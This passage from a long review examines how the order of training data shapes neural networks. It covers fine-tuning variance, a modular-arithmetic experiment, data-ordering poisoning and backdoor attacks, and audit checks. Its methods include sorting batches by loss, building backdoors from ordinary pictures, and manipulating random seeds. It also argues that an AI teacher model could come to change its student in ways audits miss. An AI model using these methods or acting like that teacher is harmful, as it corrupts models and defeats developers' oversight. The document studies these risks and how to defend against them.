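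In four AdamW tests with 64 orders each, the formula's predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.75 to 0.98. The formula predicted the ranking of the orders better than the size of the differences. The actual differences were about 62% to 80% as large as predicted.

### What shuffling does to a fine-tuning comparison

A 16-step replay is far from an ordinary training run, so Sweeney also tested a more practical choice, whether to fine-tune Llama-3.2-1B on equal parts mathematics and code or on a 70/30 mix. Sweeney trained the model on 25 different shuffles of each mix, with 512 AdamW steps per run, and measured the average loss on held-out text.

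Pairing each of the 25 runs from one mix with each of the 25 from the other gives 625 pairs. The sign-change rate below is the share of pairs in which the winning mix was not the one that won on average. The last column gives the number of shuffles per mix that a reliable comparison would need.

| Learning rate | Mean gap in loss | Standard deviation from order | Sign-change rate | Shuffles needed per mix |
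|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | +0.00159 | 0.00111 | 16.5% | about 8 |
| 0.0001 | +0.00083 | 0.00168 | 33.0% | about 65 |
| 0.0002 | −0.00127 | 0.00422 | 43.7% | about 174 |

At the highest learning rate, a developer who tried each mix once would misjudge which one is better almost half the time. But the gaps are tiny. A loss difference of 0.00159 means that one mix gives the correct next token about 0.16% more probability on average, which no user would notice. If either mix is acceptable, picking the worse one makes almost no difference.

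The number of shuffles comes from a standard power calculation. Let σ be the standard deviation from order and Δ the true gap between the two mixes. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap with a 5% significance test, each side needs

n ≥ 15.7(σ/Δ)²

For the first row this is 15.7 × (0.00111/0.00159)², or about 7.7, so eight shuffles are enough. For the last row it is 15.7 × (0.00422/0.00127)², or just over 173, so 174 are needed. The second figure is much less certain because the formula uses the true gap, and 25 shuffles give only a poor estimate of it. At the highest learning rate the mean gap is only about one standard error from zero, so the table doesn't establish that the better mix changes with the learning rate, although the signs suggest it.

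Results of other fine-tuning experiments also vary by amounts that would matter to users. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers repeated a fine-tuning run with the same data and settings but different seeds. Scores varied between runs by roughly twice the sampling error of ±3.4 percentage points implied by the benchmark's 1,000 questions. The researchers had been comparing training recipes on the assumption that repeating a recipe would give the same score. The seed controlled the starting values of the LoRA matrices as well as the shuffle, so only part of this variation may come from order.

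Published error bars can also leave out the effect of order. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that handle images and text, reports the spread over three seeds. The seed set the initial parameters and other random choices inside the model but not the shuffling, so all three runs used the batches in the same order. The paper discloses this and predicts that a different shuffle for each run would, if anything, widen the spread. To tell whether error bars reflect order, an auditor has to check what the seed controlled.

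### Why small changes early in training spread

Changing the data order and changing the initial parameters produce similar amounts of variation in final loss. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports training a 300-million-parameter model five times under each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0072 when only the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the initial parameters varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and additive, the last figure would have been about 0.0105. Five runs per condition are too few to tell which source matters more, but either one alone seems to produce most of the variation seen when both change.

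*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. Benchmark accuracy varied greatly between seeds, and substantial variation remained when the researchers fixed the data order and changed only the initial parameters. A wide spread between runs is therefore not, by itself, evidence that data order had an effect.

A likely explanation is that early training amplifies almost any disturbance. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a small image classifier, changed one slightly, and trained both on the same batches in the same order. One kind of change imitated an extra training step on a random batch, scaled down to a chosen size. They then blended the parameters of the two trained networks in different proportions and measured the loss of each blend. A rise in loss between the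 two networks is called a *barrier* and means that they have settled in different low-loss regions.

At the start of training, a change as small as 0.01% of the scale of the initial weights produced a large barrier, and altering a single weight could be enough. The same changes had much less effect only 0.5% of the way through training. By the halfway point, only changes as large as about 10% of the initial scale produced any barrier. Larger batches and a slower initial rise in the learning rate made training more stable, while Adam made it less stable.

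Earlier work used data order as the disturbance. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained two copies of a network with different data orders and different random alterations of the pictures, such as crops and flips. They then measured the error of networks made by blending the two copies' weights. When the copies separated at the start of training, the blends had much higher error than the copies for all but the smallest network, and did no better than guessing. The researchers then let the copies share the first part of training before separating them. They counted a network as stable if blending raised the error by less than two percentage points.

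| Network | Training pictures | Share of training before it became stable |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

After that point, a new random order still leads to the same low-loss region. That is reassuring about overall accuracy, but Kwok and colleagues point out that networks in the same region can perform differently on individual examples. Both studies also used random disturbances, and neither tested an order chosen to push the model in one direction for thousands of steps.

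A long pretraining run doesn't guarantee a stable fine-tuning run either. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT, an older language model, from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of the five tasks, the checkpoint with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. They saw the same tendency when they fine-tuned OLMo, a larger open model, on mathematics problems. They suspect that heavy pretraining can make a model brittle, but they haven't tested this.

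### Repeated pretraining runs

Full pretraining runs are expensive to repeat, but the existing repeats mostly gave similar results. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues added 45 training runs to the five original runs of the open Pythia models, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes, up to 410 million parameters. Every run had 143,000 steps, and at most sizes the accuracy curves for different seeds were close together.

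Two of the ten runs at the largest size were exceptions: their loss spiked suddenly and their final accuracy was worse. Their parameter statistics departed from the usual course long before the accuracy fell. An engineer monitoring the loss would have noticed the spikes, but the runs can't show whether order caused them, because the seeds changed the initial parameters along with the data.

Van der Wal and colleagues compared the models' individual answers on two sets of science questions using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Between seeds, kappa settled at about 0.5, so models with nearly the same accuracy gave different answers to many of the questions. An auditor who compares only average scores could therefore miss a change in a particular behaviour.

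Results are similar at 3 billion parameters. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether training first on artificial sequences of brackets helps a language model. It uses three seeds, each changing both the initial parameters and the data order. The ordinary model averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of benchmarks, and the brackets added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, so any one seed would have led to the same conclusion. But on a grammar test the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have suggested either a small loss or a small gain.

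For still larger models, three complete runs may take too much compute. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measures noise from the seed and from data order separately where it can, and otherwise proposes measuring how much the score varies among the last few checkpoints of a single run, which takes less compute. This gives a useful idea of how far a score fluctuates, but those checkpoints all come from one data order, so comparing them can't show whether another order would have led to a different model.

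Even deliberate sorting may leave the broad course of pretraining unchanged. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) trained Pythia models on randomly ordered text and on text sorted in three ways by linguistic features. All the runs went through the same sequence of phases. Random order gave the smaller models noisier gradients, and the differences between orderings were smaller in larger models. Sorting also tended to group text by source, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of linguistic difficulty.

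A more sensitive test detects lasting differences that accuracy scores don't reveal. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) repeated the subliminal-learning experiment on number lists with teachers and students from the same or different pretraining runs. The models were 160-million-parameter versions of Pythia, some of which shared their initial parameters or data order. They counted a transfer when the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than every control model did.

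| Teacher and student | Runs with a transfer | Median rise in probability in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Identical after pretraining | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Changing the data order roughly halved the share of successful transfers and made the remaining ones much weaker. Pretraining order evidently left differences inside the models that lasted to the end of the run. Changing the initial parameters reduced transfer even more than changing the order did.

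Even this comparison changes slightly more than order. Van der Wal and colleagues explain that the Pythia software shuffles whole documents and then packs them into fixed-length sequences. A new shuffle therefore changes which documents share a sequence and where the long ones are cut, so the models trained on the same text but not on exactly the same examples. A clean test of order would have to pack the sequences once and then shuffle only the packed sequences.

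## An experiment in which only the order of the data differed

Most of the repeated runs described so far used random orders and produced models of similar quality. LeDoux reports a much larger effect in an experiment from March 2026. Four copies of a small network started with the same parameters and were trained on the same examples in different orders. Two learned the task almost perfectly, one memorised its examples without learning the rule behind them, and one learned practically nothing.

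### Addition on a clock face

The task is addition modulo 9,973, a prime number. Sums wrap around to 0 at 9,973, much as the hours on a clock start again after 12, so 9,000 plus 2,000 gives 1,027. Each training example is a pair of numbers from 0 to 9,972 and its answer.

There are nearly 100 million such pairs. LeDoux drew 300,000 of them (0.3%) at random for training and a million others for testing. The network was a transformer, the design used for language models, with only two layers. It gave a probability for each of the 9,973 possible answers. It stored 256 adjustable values for each number, called the number's *embedding*. These values started out random, so at first 5 was no more similar to 6 than to 7,000.

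All four runs used AdamW and batches of 256, or about 1,172 updates per epoch. A run ended when the network got 99.5% of the test pairs right, or after 5,000 epochs.

| Order | Arrangement of the examples | Accuracy on the test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Stride | By the first number's remainder after division by 99, then by the first number itself; the same in every epoch | 99.5% at epoch 487 |
| Fixed random | One random shuffle, the same in every epoch | 99.5% at epoch 659 |
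| Reshuffled | A new random shuffle for every epoch | 0.30% after 5,000 epochs |
| Sorted by answer | From the lowest answer to the highest; the same in every epoch | 0.01% after 5,000 epochs |

In the stride order, the first numbers run 0, 99, 198 and so on up to 9,900, then start again with 1, 100, 199. With 9,973 possible answers, guessing would be right 0.01% of the time, so the network trained on answer-sorted data did no better than chance, and it couldn't reproduce its training examples either.

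The reshuffled network memorised every training pair but failed on new ones, as expected from earlier research. Networks on such tasks often memorise first and generalise much later, a delay known as *grokking*. With small primes and ordinary shuffling, they generally need to train on 25% to 35% of all pairs to generalise at all. Surprisingly, the networks trained in two fixed orders generalised from 0.3% of pairs.

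LeDoux's argument that the stride order removes the memorising phase depends on the embeddings, because the accuracy figures alone don't show it. The network got 90% of its training pairs right by about epoch 140, but its test accuracy stayed below 5% until about epoch 200, which looks like a short version of the usual delay.

### The frequency in the embeddings

A network can add numbers modulo 9,973 by placing them around a circle, with each number's angle proportional to its size and 9,973 equal to a full turn. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and sums of 9,973 or more wrap around automatically.

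The numbers can also go round the circle more than once. At *frequency* 1, counting from 0 to 9,973 makes one full turn, and neighbouring numbers are only 0.036 degrees apart. At frequency 101, the same count makes 101 turns and neighbours are 3.65 degrees apart, but some distant numbers nearly coincide. A network can combine several frequencies to tell all the numbers apart, much as a clock's hour and minute hands together show the time more exactly than either alone. These circular positions are called *Fourier features*, and each is stored as two coordinates, the sine and cosine of the angle.

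At frequency 101, numbers 99 apart land in almost the same place, because 99 steps of about 3.65 degrees make one full turn plus 0.94 degrees. Dividing 9,973 by 99 gives 100.7, and 101 is the nearest whole number.

The strongest frequency in the stride network's embeddings was 101 by epoch 3. Its multiples 202, 404 and 808 became prominent at epochs 21, 39 and 61. At the end of training, the 14 strongest frequencies all belonged to the series that starts at 101 and doubles at each step.

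LeDoux repeated the stride run with six seeds, each with new starting parameters and a different set of 300,000 pairs. Frequency 101 was strongest every time, even in the one run that stalled at 20% to 25% accuracy. Short runs with other strides also matched the prediction, with frequency 199 strongest at a stride of 50 and frequency 66 strongest at a stride of 150. With the fixed random order, frequency 2,205 was strongest by epoch 7, but 3,234 later overtook it.

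The number 99 does not appear as a step size in any training pair or in the collection as a whole, so the network must have learned it from the arrangement of the data. The evidence is strong because the prediction is so specific and held at three different strides, but it does not show which part of the arrangement was responsible.

### Sequence or batch membership

LeDoux's explanation is that the cross-terms between successive batches, which largely cancel under fresh shuffling, add up when the order repeats.

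But rearranging the examples also changed which ones shared a batch. The training set has about 30 pairs for each first number, so a stride batch of 256 contains about nine different first numbers, spaced 99 apart, while a random batch would contain about 250. On the circle for frequency 101, the nine numbers in a stride batch all lie within 8 degrees of each other.

This alone might produce the peak at 101. Numbers 99 apart usually get their updates as first numbers in the same batch, so those updates are computed from the same state of the model. If the updates are similar, the embeddings become similar too, and a peak at frequency 101 reflects that similarity. On this account, the peak would appear even if the batches came in a new random order every epoch. The cross-term account predicts the same peak, because successive batches are usually only about 8 degrees apart on that circle. LeDoux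 leaves separating the two accounts to future work.

A further run could separate the effect of batch membership from that of batch sequence by keeping each stride batch intact and shuffling only the order of the batches. If frequency 101 and the high accuracy still appeared, batch membership would be enough to explain them, and if both disappeared, the sequence would be essential. The fixed random order needs the same test because it also keeps the same examples together in every epoch.

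Such a test would need little compute, since LeDoux estimates that the main results take under 36 hours on one graphics card. LeDoux has also published the code, seeds and final weights. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication or a reply.

### Would an audit have noticed?

LeDoux's claim that existing audits can't detect the effect holds for checks on single examples and on the dataset as a whole. Checks on batches could have told some of the runs apart:

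| Order | Different first numbers in a batch | Different answers in a batch | Same examples together in every epoch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stride | About 9 | About 250 | Yes |
| Fixed random | About 250 | About 250 | Yes |
| Reshuffled | About 250 | About 250 | No |
| Sorted by answer | About 250 | 8 or 9 | Yes |

Label counts reveal the answer-sorted run but would miss the stride run, whose answers look random. To detect the stride run, an auditor would have to count first numbers. That's easy here because each example has only three parts, but someone could sort documents by any of countless features. Neither count would detect the fixed random order, so an auditor could find it only by comparing epochs.

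The paper's measurements also show that gradients looked unusual in at least the answer-sorted run. Over the first 500 epochs, the average gradient size was 11.2 in that run, 6.1 with reshuffling, 3.8 with the stride order and 3.4 with the fixed random order. Some of this difference may reflect how well each network had fitted its data, but an engineer would have noticed that the answer-sorted network was learning nothing.

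### One task and one set of settings

All the instrumented runs used the same seed, which LeDoux chose because the stride network took about an average time to train with it. LeDoux tried the two successful orders with five more seeds each, and 11 of the 12 runs in total generalised within 700 epochs. The reshuffled and answer-sorted orders were run with only the original seed, which LeDoux explains by noting that their failures agree with earlier research and that the work was self-funded.

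An unlucky seed probably doesn't explain a gap between 0.30% and 99.5%. The training settings are a more serious concern. *Weight decay*, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, discourages memorising and strongly affects when a network generalises. The main experiment set it to 0.1 for every order, and another value might have suited the reshuffled run better.

LeDoux did vary weight decay in a smaller version of the task, addition modulo 97 with 26.5% of all pairs used for training. The model generalised with every order except sorting by answer. The table gives the average number of epochs over five seeds.

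| Weight decay | Stride | Fixed random | Reshuffled | Saving from the fixed random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 230 | 230 | 253 | 9% |
| 0.05 | 390 | 381 | 437 | 13% |
| 0.01 | 1,375 | 1,206 | 1,776 | 32% |

Weight decay mattered much more than order in this version. Reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01 made training with reshuffling take seven times as long, while the best choice of order shortened training by less than a third. LeDoux infers that order matters most when the examples alone give the network too little information. That fits both experiments, but the smaller one also used a single layer, shorter embeddings and batches of 32, so the density of the data wasn't the only difference.

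The paper's abstract also describes the 300,000 pairs as well below established lower bounds for learning this task from shuffled data. The body of the paper is more carefully worded. It cites one lower bound, which applies to a restricted kind of learning in which a network's internal features barely change. Its other figure, about 4.6 million examples, comes from a proof that roughly that many are enough. Learning the task from 300,000 pairs is therefore consistent with both results.

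Modular arithmetic is also unusually well suited to training in a fixed order. Any sequence of numbers can be broken down into frequencies, and for this task every frequency gives a usable way to arrange numbers on a circle. Any accidental regularity in a random shuffle is therefore likely to help. The order of a set of photographs has no similar connection to what they depict, and LeDoux accepts that repeating an order may not help on other tasks.

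On ordinary tasks, repeating one order usually doesn't lower the training loss. *Learning to Shuffle* (Nguyen, Phan and Kalagnanam, 2026) compared one repeated random order with fresh shuffling on eight standard datasets, each with a constant and a shrinking learning rate. The repeated order gave a higher training loss in 14 of the 16 comparisons. For pictures of clothing, with the Adam optimizer and a constant rate, the loss was 0.038 with the repeated order and 0.023 with fresh shuffling. The only clear exception was a set of handwritten digits with a shrinking rate. These figures measure how well a model fits its training data, and the reshuffled network in the arithmetic experiment also fit its training data without trouble. They don't rule out a benefit on new examples.

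A repeated order can still affect training on tasks other than arithmetic. *Reawakening knowledge* (2024) describes networks that train on a series of tasks in a fixed cycle. The loss on a task normally rises once training moves on to others. In these networks, it began to fall again before training returned to that task, an effect the paper calls anticipatory recovery.

For language models, the bigger limitation is that repeating an order requires repeating the data. *Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training* notes that developers now often train these models for only one or a few epochs. The stride network needed 487 epochs. A sorted sequence could still affect a model in a single pass, but the slow accumulation that LeDoux describes would have little time to occur.

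### A teacher that controls the order

LeDoux is less concerned about deliberate sabotage than about an accident of optimization. Suppose that one model, the teacher, produces or selects the training data for another, the student, and that developers train the teacher to improve the student's results. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The teacher controls the order of the student's training data.
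2. The teacher's reward depends on how well the student performs.
3. Some orders make the student perform better.
4. Training the teacher on this reward will lead it to produce such orders, whether or not anyone intended it.
5. Those orders also change the student in ways that its scores don't reveal.
6. Nobody notices, because every example is legitimate and the student is doing well.

If each student became the teacher of the next, the changes could build up over several generations.

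Teachers with this kind of reward exist. In *Sherpa* (2026), one language model tutors another through a problem and is rewarded for the student's improvement. But the tutoring happens in a conversation, so the teacher has no training sequence to arrange. LeDoux thinks some commercial systems probably already combine such a reward with influence over data order, but doesn't name one.

The claim that order can improve a student's results has better support. *Teaching a Moving Student* (2026) studies training in which the student writes answers and learns from the teacher's feedback on them. Two runs started from the same checkpoint. One trained the student for 20 steps on newly written answers, then for 20 on stored answers from its initial version, and the other reversed the two stages. Putting the new answers first raised the final score by 1.61 percentage points when responses could be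 up to 16,000 tokens, and by 3.31 points at 32,000. At 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the reverse order was better. The student wrote the new answers during the stage that used them, so the two runs didn't train on exactly the same text.

*Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training* reports gains in both pretraining and fine-tuning from two ordering methods that use scores developers had already computed for selecting data. *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* (2026) provides evidence for the underlying mechanism in trained transformers. It traces the effect of swapping two updates to the curvature of the loss, as the bracket formula predicts. A stronger hypothesis in the same paper, about the function of this effect, failed a preregistered test, so sensitivity to order is easier to establish than any useful role for it.

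The closest evidence on whether a teacher would discover good orders by itself comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who had a language model write small programs for ordering data and revise them based on the resulting training loss. The best program moves the data around in blocks, sometimes in reverse, depending on how fast the loss is falling. It achieved a lower training loss than fresh shuffling in 14 of 16 comparisons, but the advantage was often smaller than the variation between runs.

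Optimization can evidently find better orders when it can adjust nothing else. The researchers were looking for orders, and their rules prohibited changes to the model, the optimizer or the learning rate. A teacher that also writes or selects the examples can increase its reward in other ways, and changing the content may well be more effective than reordering it. LeDoux argues that a teacher should easily match the fixed random order, which nobody designed. But that order succeeded in a task where almost any repeated order helps, so its success is weak evidence about other tasks.

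The order of training data can have hidden side effects, producing networks that score the same but work differently inside. The two successful arithmetic networks both reached 99.5% accuracy, but they relied on different frequencies, and only one stayed stable. In its last 100 epochs, the stride network's test accuracy sometimes fell as low as 92.7%, while the other's never dropped below 98.96%.

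Neither network has a harmful trait, however. A teacher rewarded for its students' scores has no reason to prefer one of two students that score equally well, so a harmful change would have to improve the score or arise by chance. The experiment had no teacher model, since LeDoux chose the four orders. It shows that order can matter a great deal in one task. The rest of the argument is a hypothesis about systems that nobody has yet tested in this way.

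### An independent shuffle

LeDoux's remedy is to have a separate process, which the teacher's training can't influence, shuffle the data before the student trains on them. Order would still affect the student, but only as random noise. The advantage is that this doesn't require detection, which looks difficult, partly because the paper's main measure of order effects gave similar values, 83% to 89%, in all four runs.

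Batch membership may have caused some of the arithmetic result, so the process would have to shuffle individual examples and then form new batches. Shuffling the teacher's existing batches would keep the same examples together.

An independent shuffle would also remove useful order. It would mix the two stages in *Teaching a Moving Student* and lose whatever the better sequence had gained. Data that depend on the student's progress can't be fully shuffled either. If a teacher writes each set of exercises after seeing the student's last answers, the later exercises don't exist when the earlier ones are in use. The exercises can be shuffled within each set, but the teacher still determines which material comes first.

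Shuffling also leaves the content of the data unchanged, so the short answers that Draganov and colleagues used to pass on a fondness for Ronald Reagan would remain. A developer who shuffles the data would still need to audit what the teacher writes, and an outsider would need proof that the developer had done so.

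## Attacks that change only the order of the data

An independent shuffle helps only if nobody tampers with the shuffling. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls the order of the training data can reduce some image classifiers to the accuracy of random guessing without changing any picture or label. Earlier poisoning attacks had added or altered examples. The paper also describes backdoors made from ordinary pictures, but those attacks change how often the network trains on each picture, so their effects are not purely due to order.

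### What the attacker controls

The attacker controls the *sampler*, the part of the training program that decides which examples go into the next batch, but can't change the examples, the network or the optimizer. The malicious code could be in the sampler or in the operating system, disk or storage service that delivers the data. In a large training run, different organisations may control these parts.

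To choose a harmful order, the attacker has to know roughly how large the network's loss is on each example. A *white-box* attacker has access to the network and can compute these losses directly. A *black-box* attacker has to estimate them by training a *surrogate*, a second network that learns from the same batches. This attacker passes the batches on unchanged during the first epoch while collecting the examples, then uses the surrogate's losses to choose the order in later epochs. The surrogates in the experiments were much less accurate than the networks under attack, but black-box reshuffling still worked as well as white-box reshuffling.

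The attacks rearrange the data in three ways. *Reordering* changes the order of the batches but not their contents. *Reshuffling* moves examples between batches but still uses each example once per epoch. *Replacement* fills some batches with other examples from the same dataset, so the network trains on some examples more often than others. None of the three changes the files on disk, but only reordering and reshuffling preserve the multiset of examples used in each epoch.

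Shumailov and colleagues explain the attacks with the same whole-epoch expansion that Smith and colleagues used. Finding the order that makes the expansion's order-dependent term most harmful would take too much computing, so they sort by loss, reasoning that examples with large losses usually have large gradients. An attacker can do more by reshuffling examples across batches than by reordering whole batches, because batches of similar examples differ more from one another than random batches do.

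### Damage to accuracy

The researchers tested the attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 classes) and AGNews (news articles to classify by topic). The table shows accuracy on test data. Each range covers four ways of sorting by loss, such as from low to high or alternating between the two ends.

| Training order | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
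| Batches reordered | 78.2–79.7% | 51.5–54.0% | 90.4–91.8% |
| Examples reshuffled | 26.1–31.0% | 18.0–31.4% | 56.5–89.2% |

These figures come from each run's best checkpoint. For reshuffling, that was the checkpoint after the first epoch, before the attack began. In almost all later epochs, the image classifiers were about as accurate as random guessing (10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100).

Reordering whole batches is the most direct test of the effect of order. It lowered the image classifiers' accuracy by 11 to 24 percentage points but hardly affected the news classifier. It also did little harm when the program drew new random batches in every epoch. Because that is common practice, reordering alone is less of a threat than the table suggests.

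The researchers attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier only in epoch 10 and used a random order in every other epoch, yet this was enough to set training back. Batches that each contained a single class did the most damage. Sorting the batches from low to high loss left accuracy about 3% lower at epoch 100. Frankle and colleagues had found that switching to a new random order after the first few percent of training makes little difference to where such networks end up, so a deliberately chosen order can apparently do more. The published error bars show variation between batches, not between repeated runs, so we can't tell from them how much of the 3% might be ordinary variation.

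### Backdoors from ordinary pictures

To install a backdoor, the attacker works out what update the network would make on pictures that carry a trigger and a wrong label. The attacker then looks for ordinary pictures whose combined gradient is similar and trains the network on those. This can work because two batches with similar average gradients have similar effects on the network, whatever their pictures show. All the pictures keep their correct labels, unlike in FLIP, the attack in Dey and Islam's study, which uses wrong labels to imitate the effect of planted pictures.

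Without an attack, a CIFAR-10 network put 10.9% of triggered test pictures in the attacker's chosen class, about the rate expected from guessing. Training on pictures that carried the trigger raised this to 99.7%. With ordinary pictures in batches of 32, the white-box attack reached 91.0% for a flag-like pattern and 33.9% for a pattern of nine white lines. The black-box attack reached 56.3% and 17.6% for the same patterns. Accuracy on pictures without a trigger stayed within two percentage points of normal, and most models needed three to five of the chosen batches.

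The success rate for the flag varied widely with the class the attacker chose, with a standard deviation of 13 points. Shumailov and colleagues also explain that the method controls what the network does when it makes a mistake on pictures far from its training data. Each pattern affects 30% of the picture, so a person would notice it. The results don't show that the method would work with a faint trigger like the one in Dey and Islam's study.

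Since this attack uses replacement, an auditor could detect it without knowing the sequence. A count of how often the network trained on each picture would show the extra uses. The auditor would need a record of what went into the batches, because an inventory of the stored dataset would look normal.

### The last batches and the first

Light Blue Touchpaper (2021), the Cambridge researchers' blog, gave the example of a company that collects representative data for a credit-scoring system but starts training with ten rich men and ten poor women, which makes the system secretly sexist. The paper does not test this, and later evidence suggests that data at the end of training matters more than data at the beginning.

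In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to predict from census data whether people earn at least $50,000. They measured unfairness as the average gap between men and women in the network's true-positive and false-positive rates. Fifty runs with the same shuffles but different initial parameters had similar gaps at any given epoch, with an average correlation of 0.94. When the runs had the same initial parameters but different shuffles, the correlation was only 0.04. Order affected fairness far more than initial parameters did, although the two contribute about equally to variation in a language model's final loss.

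The researchers then gave 50 fully trained networks one more epoch on the same data. They ordered the data so that the last batches had a chosen ratio of high-earning to low-earning women and the leftover examples came first. With one high earner to three low earners, the gap between men and women widened while overall accuracy held up. The gap widened even when the researchers used standard methods for reducing bias. With equal numbers of high and low earners, the new order reduced the gap about as well as those methods do.

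Networks with very different histories ended up with similar gaps after training on the same final batches. An attacker would therefore have to control the end of the run, since another epoch in random order would probably undo the effect.

In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried to damage a network of *ReLU* units by putting a short harmful sequence at the start of training. A ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If its input is always negative, it receives no gradient through its output and may never recover. With full access to the network, the researchers chose up to 100 handwritten digits whose updates would push one layer's weights down, and placed them before the rest of the 60,000 training pictures without changing any picture or label.

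| Epochs completed | Ordinary order | 100 chosen digits first | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.96% | 92.06% | 0.90 |
| 2 | 95.45% | 93.82% | 1.63 |
| 3 | 95.35% | 94.42% | 0.93 |
| 4 | 95.62% | 94.85% | 0.77 |
| 5 | 95.93% | 95.04% | 0.89 |

The network kept learning after the second epoch and recovered part of the lost accuracy. The final gap was 89 of the 10,000 test pictures. Li and colleagues ran each condition only once, and a run with 20 chosen digits finished further behind than one with 50 (0.54 points compared with 0.26). Ordinary variation between shuffles could therefore account for some of these gaps. Repeated runs with randomly chosen digits at the front would show how much.

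### Which checks would catch these attacks

Li and colleagues suggest auditing the sample order but haven't tested this, so the last column below is based on how each attack works.

| Attack | Same multiset? | Same batches? | Most promising check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering by loss | Yes | Yes | The loss at each step, which would show a pattern within each epoch |
| Reshuffling by loss | Yes | No | Accuracy on test data |
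| Single-class batches | Yes | No | Label counts per batch |
| Replacement backdoor | No | No | A count of how often each example was used |
| Skewed last batches | Yes | No | Counts of group and label per batch |
| Chosen examples at the start | Yes | No | Comparison with the intended order |

Training accuracy would be a poor guide to whether someone had tampered with the order. When Shumailov and colleagues reordered the CIFAR-10 batches, training accuracy was above 99%, compared with 95.5% normally, even though test accuracy fell. One way of reshuffling the news articles gave 94.4% accuracy on training data but 56.5% on test data. The 100 chosen digits might escape all the routine checks, since they make up only 0.17% of the data and the accuracy curve looks normal.

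To defend against these attacks, a test of randomness has to examine the order in which data reaches the network. In Shumailov and colleagues' set-up, the random number generator works properly and the attacker rearranges the data afterwards, so testing the generator would not reveal the attack.

An attacker could also target the random number generator. In *One RNG to Rule Them All*, Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026) describe attacks through its seed, software libraries and the machine-learning framework. To their knowledge, none of the frameworks they studied runs its generators through a full set of statistical tests. Keras, a widely used framework, has a fixed piece of text as its default seed, and anyone who knows a run's seed can work out the batch order in advance.

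Passing such tests wouldn't guarantee safety either, because a tampered generator can still look random. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes an attack that changes one bit in every 64 and still passes the tests of NIST, the US standards agency, at their default settings. The attack undermines a method for certifying that a model is robust, so it isn't evidence about data order.

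### Why not change the data instead?

The statistician Andrew Gelman raised the obvious objection in his blog post *Manipulating a machine-learning method by feeding it doctored training data*. He suggested that somebody who can change the order of the data should be able to change the data too.

Changing the data is more effective than reordering it. In a separate attack, Li and colleagues added 200 synthetic pictures to the training set, and in most cases accuracy after five epochs fell to between 86% and 88%, even though they shuffled the data. This did about ten times as much damage as their reordering. FLIP's wrong labels also produced a more reliable backdoor than Shumailov and colleagues got by reordering ordinary pictures.

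One of Gelman's readers replied that some attackers can influence only the order. For example, a contributor to a software project could add a line that fixes the random seed, supposedly to make training reproducible. Altering the data also leaves evidence, because anyone with an original copy can compare it with the altered one. An order-only attack therefore makes most sense against a developer who verifies the files but not the sampler. Another reader doubted that such an attack would go unnoticed, since engineers usually monitor accuracy from batch to batch. This monitoring would probably expose crude attacks, but not one made through the seed.

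No statistical test can detect a seed chosen for its effects, because the resulting shuffle is ordinary. But choosing a seed is a much weaker attack than constructing an order. If results follow a bell curve, the most extreme of 1,000 random orders will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations from the average. In Sweeney's comparison of fine-tuning mixes, the largest standard deviation in average loss across orders was 0.00422, so an attacker could shift that loss by about 0.014 with 1,000 training runs. A behaviour that varies more between shuffles, such as the fairness gap in the census experiment, would be easier to manipulate.

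A reader of *Manipulating Machine-Learning Systems through the Order of the Training Data* (2022), a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, recommended reshuffling in every epoch. This would help against somebody who supplies the data in a bad order, for example by influencing the order in which a crawler visits web pages, but not if the attacker's code runs after the shuffle. Developers would then need evidence of the order the network trained on, which is why Shumailov and colleagues want them to be able to show where the randomness in their batches came from.

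### Language models

Nobody appears to have demonstrated an attack on a large language model that changes only the order of its training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* varies the position of harmful examples in fine-tuning, but the attacker also writes those examples. Shumailov and colleagues report that their backdoor method also works on language tasks, but they tested it on small models, and it relies on replacement.

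A black-box attack would be harder to carry out on large models. The attack on image classifiers used the whole first epoch to collect data, but language models often train for only one or a few epochs, so the attacker would have to read ahead in the stored data or know it beforehand. Reordering large batches would also be less effective, because random batches become more alike as they grow, though an attacker who could choose the examples in each batch would avoid this problem.

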